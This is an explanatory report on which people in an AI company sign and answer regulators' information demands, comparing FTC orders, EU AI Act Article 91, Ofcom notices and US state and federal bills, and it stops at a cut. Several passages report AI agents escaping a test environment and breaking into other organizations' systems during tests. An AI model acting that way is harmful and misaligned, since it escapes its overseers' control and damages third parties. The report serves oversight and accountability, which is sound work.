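# Who in an AI company should answer a regulator's formal demand for information

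## What a formal information demand is and who can answer it

An information demand is a regulator's written requirement, backed by law, that a company supply specific information by a set date. Tax authorities and financial supervisors have long used such demands, and regulators now send them to AI companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, voted to send one to each of seven companies whose chatbots can serve as companions. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to report, among much else, how it had tested its products for harmful effects before release, the testers' qualifications, and the job title of whoever had approved the release.

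Regulators want such powers because the developers hold most of the facts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) could tell a government: the design of current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety evaluations, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and cases where internal safeguards failed or staff did not adopt them. One employee is unlikely to know all of this, but someone has to receive the demand, collect the facts and sign the answer, and someone has to bear the consequences if the answer is false.

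Formal demands contain much the same information in Britain and the European Union. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the British law on harmful online content, the communications regulator Ofcom must say in each information notice what it wants, why, in what form and by when, and must explain the consequences of not complying. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request information from providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission, which sent requests to AI developers in August 2026, must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, the information it requires, the deadline for replying, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

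### How a demand differs from other ways of getting information

A voluntary request can contain the same questions as a formal demand, but a company may decline to answer it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) told clients that the FTC can go to federal court when a company does not comply with one of its orders, and that the company can petition the agency to limit or quash the order. A regulator can send a formal demand and a voluntary request together. In the cover letter to its order, the FTC (2025) added that it would be happy to consider any further information the company thought relevant.

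Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) treats informal and formal questions more like stages of one process. When Ofcom means to rely on something a company told it informally, it generally follows up with a formal notice to confirm that the information is accurate and complete. If Ofcom asks a company to clarify its answer to a notice, even in a casual-looking email, the clarification counts as part of the answer, and Ofcom can take enforcement action if the company fails to give it. Ofcom's *Statement* (2024) records that the guidance was revised in December 2025 to add notices about preserving data.

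A standing duty to report incidents applies even if the regulator asks nothing. The law describes a kind of event in advance, and the company must notice when one happens, decide whether it qualifies, and tell the regulator if it does. With an information demand, the regulator has already chosen the subject.

In an inspection, officials gather the information themselves. Nobody in the company writes an answer, although staff may have to explain what the inspectors find. Ofcom can enter a company's premises with a warrant, or in some circumstances without one. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model through a programming interface or with access to its source code. Inspections and information demands overlap, since Ofcom can also use an information notice to make a company test its own algorithms or let an official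 watch such a test remotely as it happens.

In a legislative hearing, members of a parliament or congress question a named witness, usually in public, and the witness replies on the spot. The regulator's nearest equivalent is the compulsory interview. Once Ofcom has opened an investigation, it can require a current or former officer or employee of the company to attend and answer questions. An interviewee who knowingly or recklessly gives a false reply personally commits an offence. When a company answers a written demand, the person who writes the reply is not necessarily the one who commits an offence if it is false, which makes it harder to decide who should answer.

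Officials have some freedom in choosing among these instruments. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes regulatory supervision as giving officials both information-gathering powers and significant discretion. That discretion has limits, and Ofcom, for example, commits to typically using the least burdensome power that will serve its purpose. Under *§ 53.1580 Information requests* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must prepare its reasons before it sends a request, except when it is checking that a plant complies with the terms of its existing licence.

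### Five roles

The *addressee* is the person or company to whom the regulator legally directs the demand, usually the company. For example, Ofcom's *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025) went to 4chan Community Support LLC, the company behind a message board, and began "Dear Sir / Madam". An individual can also be an addressee, because Ofcom may send a notice to anyone who appears to hold the information or be able to obtain it.

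The *contact point* is the person named to receive the regulator's inquiries. Ofcom copied the 4chan notice to three general mailboxes, for advertising, press and business development, and wanted an answer fifteen days later. The role matters because a notice that Ofcom sends by email counts as served after 48 hours unless someone proves otherwise, even if nobody has acknowledged it. The contact point need not be an employee. The FTC, for example, proposed to discuss its order by telephone with the company "or your designated counsel".

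The next role is the *compiler*, who gathers the facts. A broad demand will probably need several compilers, since different departments hold the test results, complaints and revenue figures. The FTC required each company to name everyone who had prepared the response or supervised its preparation, and to produce the documents they had consulted.

The *signatory* signs the answer and vouches for it. Regulators have different rules about who this should be. The FTC wanted the signature of a company official who had personally prepared the report or supervised its preparation. In the EU, the answer comes from someone authorized to represent the company by law or under its statutes, or from a duly authorized lawyer. Ofcom expects an established business to have "an appropriate senior manager" sign off the response before submission, as part of an internal check. A signatory who did not gather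 the facts may first ask lower-level managers to sign internal statements, a practice known as sub-certification.

The last role is the *person liable* for a false or missing answer, who may not be the person who signs it. Under Article 91, a client remains fully responsible for wrong information even when a lawyer supplies it.

In this invented case, a different person holds each of the five roles. A regulator asks an AI developer how many times in the past year its newest model helped a tester break into a computer system. The regulator addresses the demand to the chief executive, but it goes to a regulatory affairs manager, the company's registered contact point. The head of evaluations searches the test logs and counts 14 cases, and the general counsel signs a letter giving that number. The country's law makes the chief risk officer liable for safety information, but that officer is travelling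 and never sees the letter. The true number is 19. The search missed five cases from tests run by an outside contractor, whose results were in another system.

### The three candidates

A company could share out these roles in many ways, but the argument about AI developers mostly concerns three kinds of people.

The chief executive controls budgets and staffing, usually makes the final decision on whether and when to release a model, and can order any department to open its files. But she tends to learn about particular hazards from summaries. She may have read that a model passed its safety tests without knowing which tests the team ran or how close the result was.

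An accountable officer is a senior manager, other than the chief executive, whom the company or the law makes personally responsible for a defined area or a particular answer. The title might be chief risk officer, chief compliance officer or general counsel. The officer typically knows the area's procedures and who carries them out, and can demand records from its staff, but depends on colleagues for anything outside it. Whether the officer can stop a release varies by company.

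The safety specialist is someone, such as an engineer, an evaluator or the head of a safety team, who knows the hazard directly but does not run the company. She knows what a test measured, which runs failed and what nobody tried. She controls the test and the first written account of it, but normally not the release date or the final wording of what the company tells a regulator. Her job depends on the people who control those decisions.

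The FTC's questions partly followed this division. For each assessment made before release, it asked for the job titles and credentials of the people mainly involved and, separately, for the job title of whoever was responsible for approving the release. Developers can also write the division down in advance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a fictional frontier developer, has a section on responsibility for risk, with headings on defining responsibilities and allocating resources to match.

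In real companies, these roles overlap. The chief executive of a start-up may have run the tests herself, and a head of safety who is also an executive could be either a specialist or an accountable officer. The candidates differ in their combination of first-hand knowledge and authority over others.

### Liability, falsehood and the signature

Corporate liability means that the company itself commits the breach and pays for it. *Article 101* in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for a missing or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The company's owners ultimately bear that loss. The article sets no fine for the employee who wrote the answer or the executive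 who approved it.

An individual who is personally liable may face a fine, a criminal record or prison. Personal and company liability often coexist. Under the British Act, a company officer commits the same offence as the company if the officer consented to or connived in the offence, or if it is attributable to the officer's neglect. Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager for a particular notice, who then has duties of their own.

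The blame for a false answer depends on the state of mind of the person who gave it. In the invented case, the count of 14 omitted the contractor's five cases. If the head of evaluations knew about those cases and left them out, the falsehood was *knowing*. If she suspected that results were missing and sent the figure anyway, it was *reckless*. If she never thought of the contractor, though any competent person compiling the count would have checked, it was *careless*, which lawyers call negligent.

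The EU and Britain treat careless false answers differently. In the EU, a provider can be fined for one, because Article 101 covers providers that act "intentionally or negligently". In Britain, a company commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom information that is false in a material respect. The penalties include fines and imprisonment, though only people can be imprisoned. A careless error can still put the company in breach of the notice, and Ofcom can impose a civil penalty for that. Ofcom can prosecute over such a breach only if, among other conditions, it has issued a further formal decision and the company has failed to obey it.

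A company knows things only through its people, and however a statute is worded, the person who signs the company's answer may not know all the relevant facts. If the head of evaluations hid the five cases and the general counsel signed in good faith, the general counsel did not lie, but whether the company did depends on whose knowledge the law attributes to it. American federal courts readily attribute to a company what an employee did within the scope of her job. English criminal law has traditionally looked to the few people who direct the company, though Parliament has widened that test for some crimes.

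Some regulators require an oath or affirmation, a formal promise that a statement is true, which exposes the signer to penalties if it is knowingly false. An affirmation has the same legal effect as an oath but no religious content. According to the eCFR, a plant operator that receives a "demand for information" from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must admit or deny each allegation in a written answer under oath or affirmation. The NRC's *RIS 01-018* (2001), a notice to licence holders, gives the main purpose as making the signer more aware of the legal obligation to tell the truth. That modest claim is fair, because knowingly and wilfully lying to a federal agency about a material fact is generally a crime under American federal law even without an oath or affirmation.

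The same notice allows a signed declaration instead of a visit to a notary. The signatory must declare "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct", using the prescribed sentence verbatim. The signatory must also be a "duly authorized officer", but the NRC accepts any representative whom senior management has authorized in writing, in advance, to sign official documents. In 2001 the usual signatory was a senior officer such as the vice president in charge of a site.

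The NRC's sentence does not allow a knowledge qualifier, such as "to the best of my knowledge", which limits what a signatory vouches for. Without one, the general counsel in the invented case vouches that the number was 14, not just that he believed it was. The difference matters less in a criminal court than the wording suggests, because a person who swears to a false statement he honestly believes does not commit perjury. It matters more to the regulator who has to rely on the answer, especially if the signatory made no inquiries and so knew little. Ofcom asks companies that doubt the accuracy of an answer to explain the problem. Such a caveat is more informative than a qualifier covering the whole document, because it identifies which part may be wrong.

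The question is which of the five roles the law should assign to the chief executive, which to an accountable officer and which to a safety specialist. A legislature can assign all five roles by statute, or assign one or two and let the company fill the rest. It can also split a role, for instance by requiring a specialist to sign the technical part of an answer and the chief executive to sign the whole.

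## The first formal demands on AI developers, 2024 to 2026

### Who answers under Article 91

Article 91 of the EU AI Act settles three of the five roles. The provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market, receives the demand and is liable for the answer. Whoever supplies the answer must be the company's lawyer or have the power to represent it. The company decides who fills the other two roles, including who gathers the facts.

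According to the European Commission's text of the article, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may request the documentation that providers must already draw up, such as a model's technical description. It may also request any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its own work. The Commission does not have to name a person who should reply.

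Under paragraph 5, a company replies through "the persons authorised to represent them by law or by their statutes". "Statutes" here means the company's own governing documents, such as its articles of association or bylaws. Mistral AI is a French simplified joint-stock company. For companies of that type, the law gives the president power to represent the company, and the articles can extend that power to a general manager. American company law leaves more to the bylaws and the board, which usually give the chief executive wide authority and can authorize other officers too. A chief executive will therefore almost always qualify, while a general counsel or chief risk officer qualifies only if the company has given them that authority. A head of evaluations normally will not qualify, even if she wrote most of the answer.

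The company can also leave the task to "lawyers duly authorised to act", so a law firm that has never seen a safety test can submit the entire answer. EU legislators took this arrangement almost word for word from the Commission's procedure in competition cases, where lawyers routinely answer questions about prices and market shares. It works less well for questions about safety, because a lawyer can check a sales figure against the accounts but has to rely on the people who ran a test to judge whether it was thorough. Article 91 does not require her to name those people, swear an oath or describe her inquiries.

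Before it fines a provider under Article 101 for a wrong answer, the European Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives officials five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts this period, up to a normal limit of ten years, so a company may have to defend an answer long after the person who compiled it has left.

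The same regulation comes closest to requiring a named individual. Anyone sending the Commission documents digitally must attach a qualified electronic signature, the most strictly verified kind in EU law, which only a natural person can create. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as never received. The signature rule is worded generally, but the regulation mainly concerns model evaluations and fining proceedings, so a company could argue that the rule does not cover ordinary replies under Article 91. The signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not make the signer vouch for the facts in it.

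Most of the largest developers are American, so their authorized representative in the EU may also answer a demand. Article 54 of the Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint one before putting a general-purpose model on the European market, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models). The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation. It also keeps a copy for ten years and gives the AI Office information on request. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the provider, or to both, so one person or firm can be contact point, addressee and signatory.

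The representative may be a subsidiary or an outside firm. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes as a partner in a firm that represents model providers. Such a firm knows what regulators expect but depends on the developer for almost every fact. Unusually, it must end the appointment and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking its obligations. An employee who thinks an answer is false has no equivalent option. Any fine still falls on the provider after it appoints a representative, since Article 101 applies to providers.

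### The requests of August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. For a year before that, its AI Office had held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission described these as its first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue was not sufficient. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express, and an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

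The first formal requests came later that month, in two sets. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that one set asked developers of advanced models how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal inquiries. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing that risk.

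More than 30 companies received requests. Euractiv applied that figure to the copyright questions alone, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave it as the total for both subjects. He was quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, and his own words are the better evidence. The Commission did not publish the number for each set, and at first it did not name the recipients. By October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

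The Commission probably sent the requests on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. That was a Monday, which fits Euractiv's statement that the Commission had acted "this week", and a firm representing providers was well placed to know. The legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had both reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted the post.

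A more important disagreement is over whether the companies had to reply. The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The Commission needs a formal decision to compel an answer. Mondaq describes the same two-step procedure for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75 of the Act, such as products made by the developer of the underlying model.

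Article 91, however, provides for only one kind of request. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine, separately from giving a wrong answer. The recipients therefore had to reply, whatever the requests were called. Regnier called them simple requests when explaining why he would not name the companies, and he probably meant only that no one had been accused of anything.

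Euractiv describes a gentler sequence, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't reply to the first, and may then fine it. That may turn out to be the Commission's practice, but Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine. The Commission would still have a good reason to send one, because it can fine only intentional or negligent failures. A company that ignored a document headed "simple" could plead an honest misunderstanding, but that plea would be much weaker after a second request.

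No company seems to have tested the point. In November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had replied and officials were analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

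Both companies had already filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports did not give her the whole picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If she is right, choosing a better signatory will not be enough to make the answer accurate. Nobody can truthfully state the number of incidents until someone has searched the logs, so a chief executive and a head of safety would both depend on that search. The head of safety is more likely to know which logs exist and what they don't record.

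The less the Commission can check a company's answers itself, the more it has to rely on whoever prepared them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a policy organization, considered the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

OpenAI and Anthropic might also contest the November questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the hacking incidents. The Act excludes research and testing on a model before its release, and the incidents happened during tests, so a company could argue that information about an unreleased model is not "necessary" for assessing its compliance. The argument is weaker for a model already on sale in Europe, because its provider must keep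 assessing the model's risks. Virkkunen described formal investigations in November as a possible next step.

### Commitment 8 and the people behind the answer

Many developers have accepted more detailed rules about internal responsibility than the Act's. Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their legal duties, and the Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. Under Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, signatories must define and allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk.

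*Risk oversight* means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk, and the Code suggests a board committee for it. *Risk ownership* means managing the risks themselves, and it belongs to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or the head of product. *Risk support and monitoring* means helping and checking on those executives, which the Code gives to a senior person who does not run such activities, such as a chief risk officer. *Risk assurance* means independently telling the board whether the arrangements work, which is a job for internal audit or an outside reviewer. The Code's examples for these four responsibilities do not include the chief executive, although a company could assign her one of them.

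In October 2026 the EU published the European Commission's legal study of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which contains the four responsibilities, because that measure most needs clarification. It interprets the measure through its ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and its purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also recommends priorities for implementing each part of the commitment and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Both the commitment and the study address who manages risk, but neither specifies who answers a request under Article 91.

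A company could therefore follow Commitment 8 fully and still let outside counsel write to the AI Office without showing the letter to its chief risk officer. In the invented case of the 14 reported break-ins, the error would have gone uncorrected. Commitment 8 does make such an error easier to avoid. Measure 8.2 requires that people with risk responsibilities have adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information, so a chief risk officer would have good grounds to insist on seeing the outside contractor's results. Providers must also describe how they allocate these responsibilities in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage severe risks. The AI Office can use that description to see who should have known about a hazard and direct its next question accordingly. However, the Code does not give the office a power like Ofcom's to make a company name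 a manager.

### The FTC's special-report orders and the 2026 investigation

The American approach to choosing a signatory is different. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file special reports, under oath if it chooses, without suspecting them of anything. It used this power on AI developers in January 2024, more than two years before the European Commission's first requests. The FTC announced that it had sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud computing companies. According to ExecutiveGov, each company had 45 days to explain matters such as the reasons for a deal and the oversight rights that came with it. These were questions for a finance or legal department, and safety staff could have contributed little.

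The seven orders that the FTC issued in September 2025 on companion chatbots dealt more directly with the work of safety teams. They asked how companies reduced harm to children, told users and parents about risks, enforced their age limits and used personal information from conversations. In both years the FTC addressed its orders to companies and named no officer as personally responsible. It sent OpenAI's 2024 order to OpenAI, Inc., the non-profit parent, but the 2025 order to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an operating subsidiary.

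The FTC's orders differ from Article 91 in who must sign the response. Their usual wording requires the official who prepared the report, or supervised its preparation, to swear to its contents. An outside lawyer does not qualify, nor does a chief executive who only approved the final text. A head of safety could sign if she counts as an official and ran the work. Even so, the rule does not ensure that the signer understands the report. A director of regulatory affairs who spent six weeks collecting other people's answers has supervised its preparation, but may understand none of the tests it describes.

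On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed an FTC inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, the independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents with their agents. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), citing Reuters, called it the first official American enforcement action over runaway AI agents. Including METR gives the FTC access to specialists who examined the incidents and whose careers do not depend on the developers' managers.

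In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, as first reported by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Press reports called them subpoenas, but the FTC normally uses a civil investigative demand in consumer-protection cases, and the statute behind it specifies who must sign the response. A person responsible for answering the questions must swear that the company has supplied all the information required. For documents, someone who knows how the company found and produced them must sign a sworn certificate. Both people vouch mainly that the response is complete, so neither needs to be senior or to know much about AI safety.

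The FTC next sought testimony from executives. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cited a source who said the agency planned to question the top executives of both companies. On 26 October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had sent Anthropic demands for testimony. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By early November, the agency had not identified the Anthropic executives, given a date, or announced legal action against OpenAI or Anthropic.

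The missing names matter because the FTC can obtain testimony in two ways. It can summon a particular person, who answers from her own knowledge. It can also direct the demand to the company and list the subjects it wants to cover. The company then chooses one or more people to speak for it. They must testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out, so they must prepare. If the FTC wants to learn what a chief executive knew before a release, it has to summon her. Testimony on behalf of the company may be more useful for learning how an agent escaped from a test, since an engineer can give it.

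### OpenAI's witness in Australia

In October 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and former general counsel, gave the company's evidence to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, rather than Sam Altman, its chief executive. An Australian committee can do little in practice to compel an executive who lives in California to appear, so a foreign developer has considerable influence over whom it sends. Kwon knew the company's legal position and its dealings with governments from his career there, and he had taken part in senior decisions, but he was not a safety specialist who ran the tests.

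Committee members can find the limits of a witness's knowledge more quickly in a hearing than through written answers. They can follow a vague reply with a narrower question, and a witness who has only read a briefing soon runs out of detail. But Australian committees also let witnesses take a question "on notice", which means the company answers later in writing. Colleagues can then look up the facts and lawyers can settle the wording, and the committee may never learn who supplied either.

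## Who answers under American frontier AI laws and bills

Like Article 91, most American laws on frontier AI leave most of the choice of signatory to the company. The main exception would have been SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. It required a senior officer to sign a statement every year. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

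Most of the duties in these laws and bills apply whether or not a regulator demands information, but they still matter when one does. The regulator will often ask about something the company has already filed, and the person who signed the filing is the obvious one to ask.

### SB 1047's oath and signature

The June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required developers to certify their compliance each year to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer would have had to sign the certification "under penalty of perjury". The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. The certification had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, such as helping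 someone make a biological weapon, and the results of the company's tests for them. It also had to include an assessment of the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent harm.

A chief technology officer usually understands how a company trains and tests its models, and has the authority to demand records from the staff who do it. But in a large company she may spend her time on data centres and hiring, and know little more about a particular safety test than the chief executive does. The chief executive could sign instead, but a head of safety could do so only if she ranked at least as high as the chief technology officer.

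A developer could also escape most of the bill's duties by certifying, under the same penalty of perjury, that a model would not come close to having a hazardous capability. The bill specified no rank for the signatory, so a junior employee could apparently have signed, even though only a senior officer could certify that a potentially dangerous model complied with the rules.

Start-up investors objected to the oath. Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, argued in a June 2024 letter that a developer who failed to foresee a misuse of her software could go to jail. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this was false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie.

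Wiener was right about the ordinary case, but the critics were more right than he allowed. The officer had to certify compliance with a whole section of the bill, including whether the company's protocol gave "reasonable assurance" against serious harm, and competent engineers can disagree about that. California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement that the signer does not know to be true like one she knows to be false, so an officer who signed without checking could not safely have pleaded ignorance. A cautious officer would probably have asked her staff for sub-certifications first, as executives do before they certify company accounts.

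In August 2024 Wiener announced amendments that removed the perjury clause, the bill's only criminal penalty. He said opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter companies from lying to the government.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) kept the signature requirement. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign a "statement of compliance", which now went to the state attorney general. The first statement was due within 30 days of a model's release, and another was due each year while the model stayed in use.

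The final text also added a requirement that the statement describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed and the tests that supported her conclusion. The statement also had to give contact details for any third parties the company had relied on.

This would probably have been more useful to a regulator than the oath, which shows only that the officer was willing to risk prosecution. In the invented case, where the company reported 14 break-ins instead of 19, such a statement would have listed the test logs the officer had reviewed. If the list included only the company's own logs, an official could have asked whether outside contractors had run any tests.

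The civil penalty was weaker than Wiener's announcement suggested. The attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model ($10 million if that cost was $100 million), and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. But the penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill set no fine for a false statement of compliance that had harmed nobody, although a court could still order an injunction or other relief. In July, Anthropic had asked lawmakers to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. The bill also set no penalty for the officer who signed the statement.

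Safety specialists could also go directly to the regulator, because a developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general about a suspected violation or punish them for doing so. The developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the reports with uninvolved officers and directors at least quarterly. A signing officer who had received those reports would have found it hard to claim that she had not been warned.

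In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for regulating models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He did not mention the signature.

### State laws without a signatory

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without any signature requirement. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, among other subjects. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. These duties fall on the company, which can choose who prepares and sends each document.

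SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence gives the company a reason to record who compiled an answer, even though nobody has to sign it. In the invented case, the general counsel plainly believed the figure of 14, but whether it was reasonable depends on what the head of evaluations searched and whether anyone asked her about contractors.

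SB 53 contains no special power to question a developer, but the attorney general can use a general investigative power to subpoena records and send written questions. The law protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report certain dangers to the attorney general, so a safety specialist can still reach the regulator when the company leaves her out of its official answer.

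New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended law closely follows SB 53 instead. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties also apply to violations of the law's ban on false statements about risk. As in California, no officer has to sign or certify the company's safety documents.

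Unlike California, New York created an office to supervise frontier developers, within its Department of Financial Services, and requires large developers to register with it. Section 1428, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars these companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's trading names, offices and main owners, as well as the names and details of "a point of contact, secondary contact, and tertiary contact".

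The first contact is responsible for receiving inquiries about the law from the office or any other government body. The second and third are presumably substitutes, since the section gives them no duties. The section does not require any of the three to have a particular rank, expertise or authority, or to sign an answer. A company could name its chief executive, its head of safety, a junior member of its policy team or an outside lawyer.

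This modest rule means New York's office will have three names on file before anything goes wrong, whereas Ofcom had only general mailboxes to which it could copy its notice to 4chan. The office will keep the contact details private when it publishes its list of registered developers. A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information in the statement changes materially. The first contact's departure would probably count as a material change, because otherwise the office would be writing to someone who had left.

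The penalties are small. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or correct false information in one. A company that left a false name on file for a year would owe $365,000. A company that lied but promptly corrected the statement might owe almost nothing under this section, though other penalties could still apply.

The office could ask for more than the section requires, since it decides the form of the statement and can require additional information. It could follow the example of the Department of Financial Services, which already makes banks and insurers file an annual statement about their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by both the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer. Requiring a similar pair of signatures for AI would combine the chief executive's authority with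 the knowledge of someone much closer to the hazard.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a national version of these duties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

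The bill's contact rule is almost the same as New York's. A large frontier developer must name a primary, secondary and tertiary point of contact, and the primary contact is responsible for receiving inquiries under the Act. Like New York's law, the bill specifies no rank and requires no signature. But it requires renewal every year instead of every two, and a company that files false information would owe $10,000 a day, ten times New York's figure. The bill would also cover smaller companies than New York's law does. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.

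No officer of the developer has to sign anything else either, and the only people who must sign anything are outside the company. The company must publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and regularly summarize the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, but it can send all of these unsigned.

Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework.

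Both requirements come almost word for word from SB 1047, which also required the developer to designate such people. The FRONTIER Act requires only that the framework cover "internal governance practices", so the auditor would assess appointments that the Act does not expressly require. *Empowerment* is the more useful half of the phrase, because the auditor would have to check not only that a company has a chief risk officer, for example, but also whether that officer can delay a release, get more staff for a test or see a contractor's results.

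A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must also hire a federally licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months. That organization's lead partner signs a certification that the report is accurate and omits no material information, and that the organization is qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The developer must then send the government its own report within 30 days, which must include the lead partner's name, email address and telephone number but need not name any of the developer's own staff.

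#### Getting information without a subpoena

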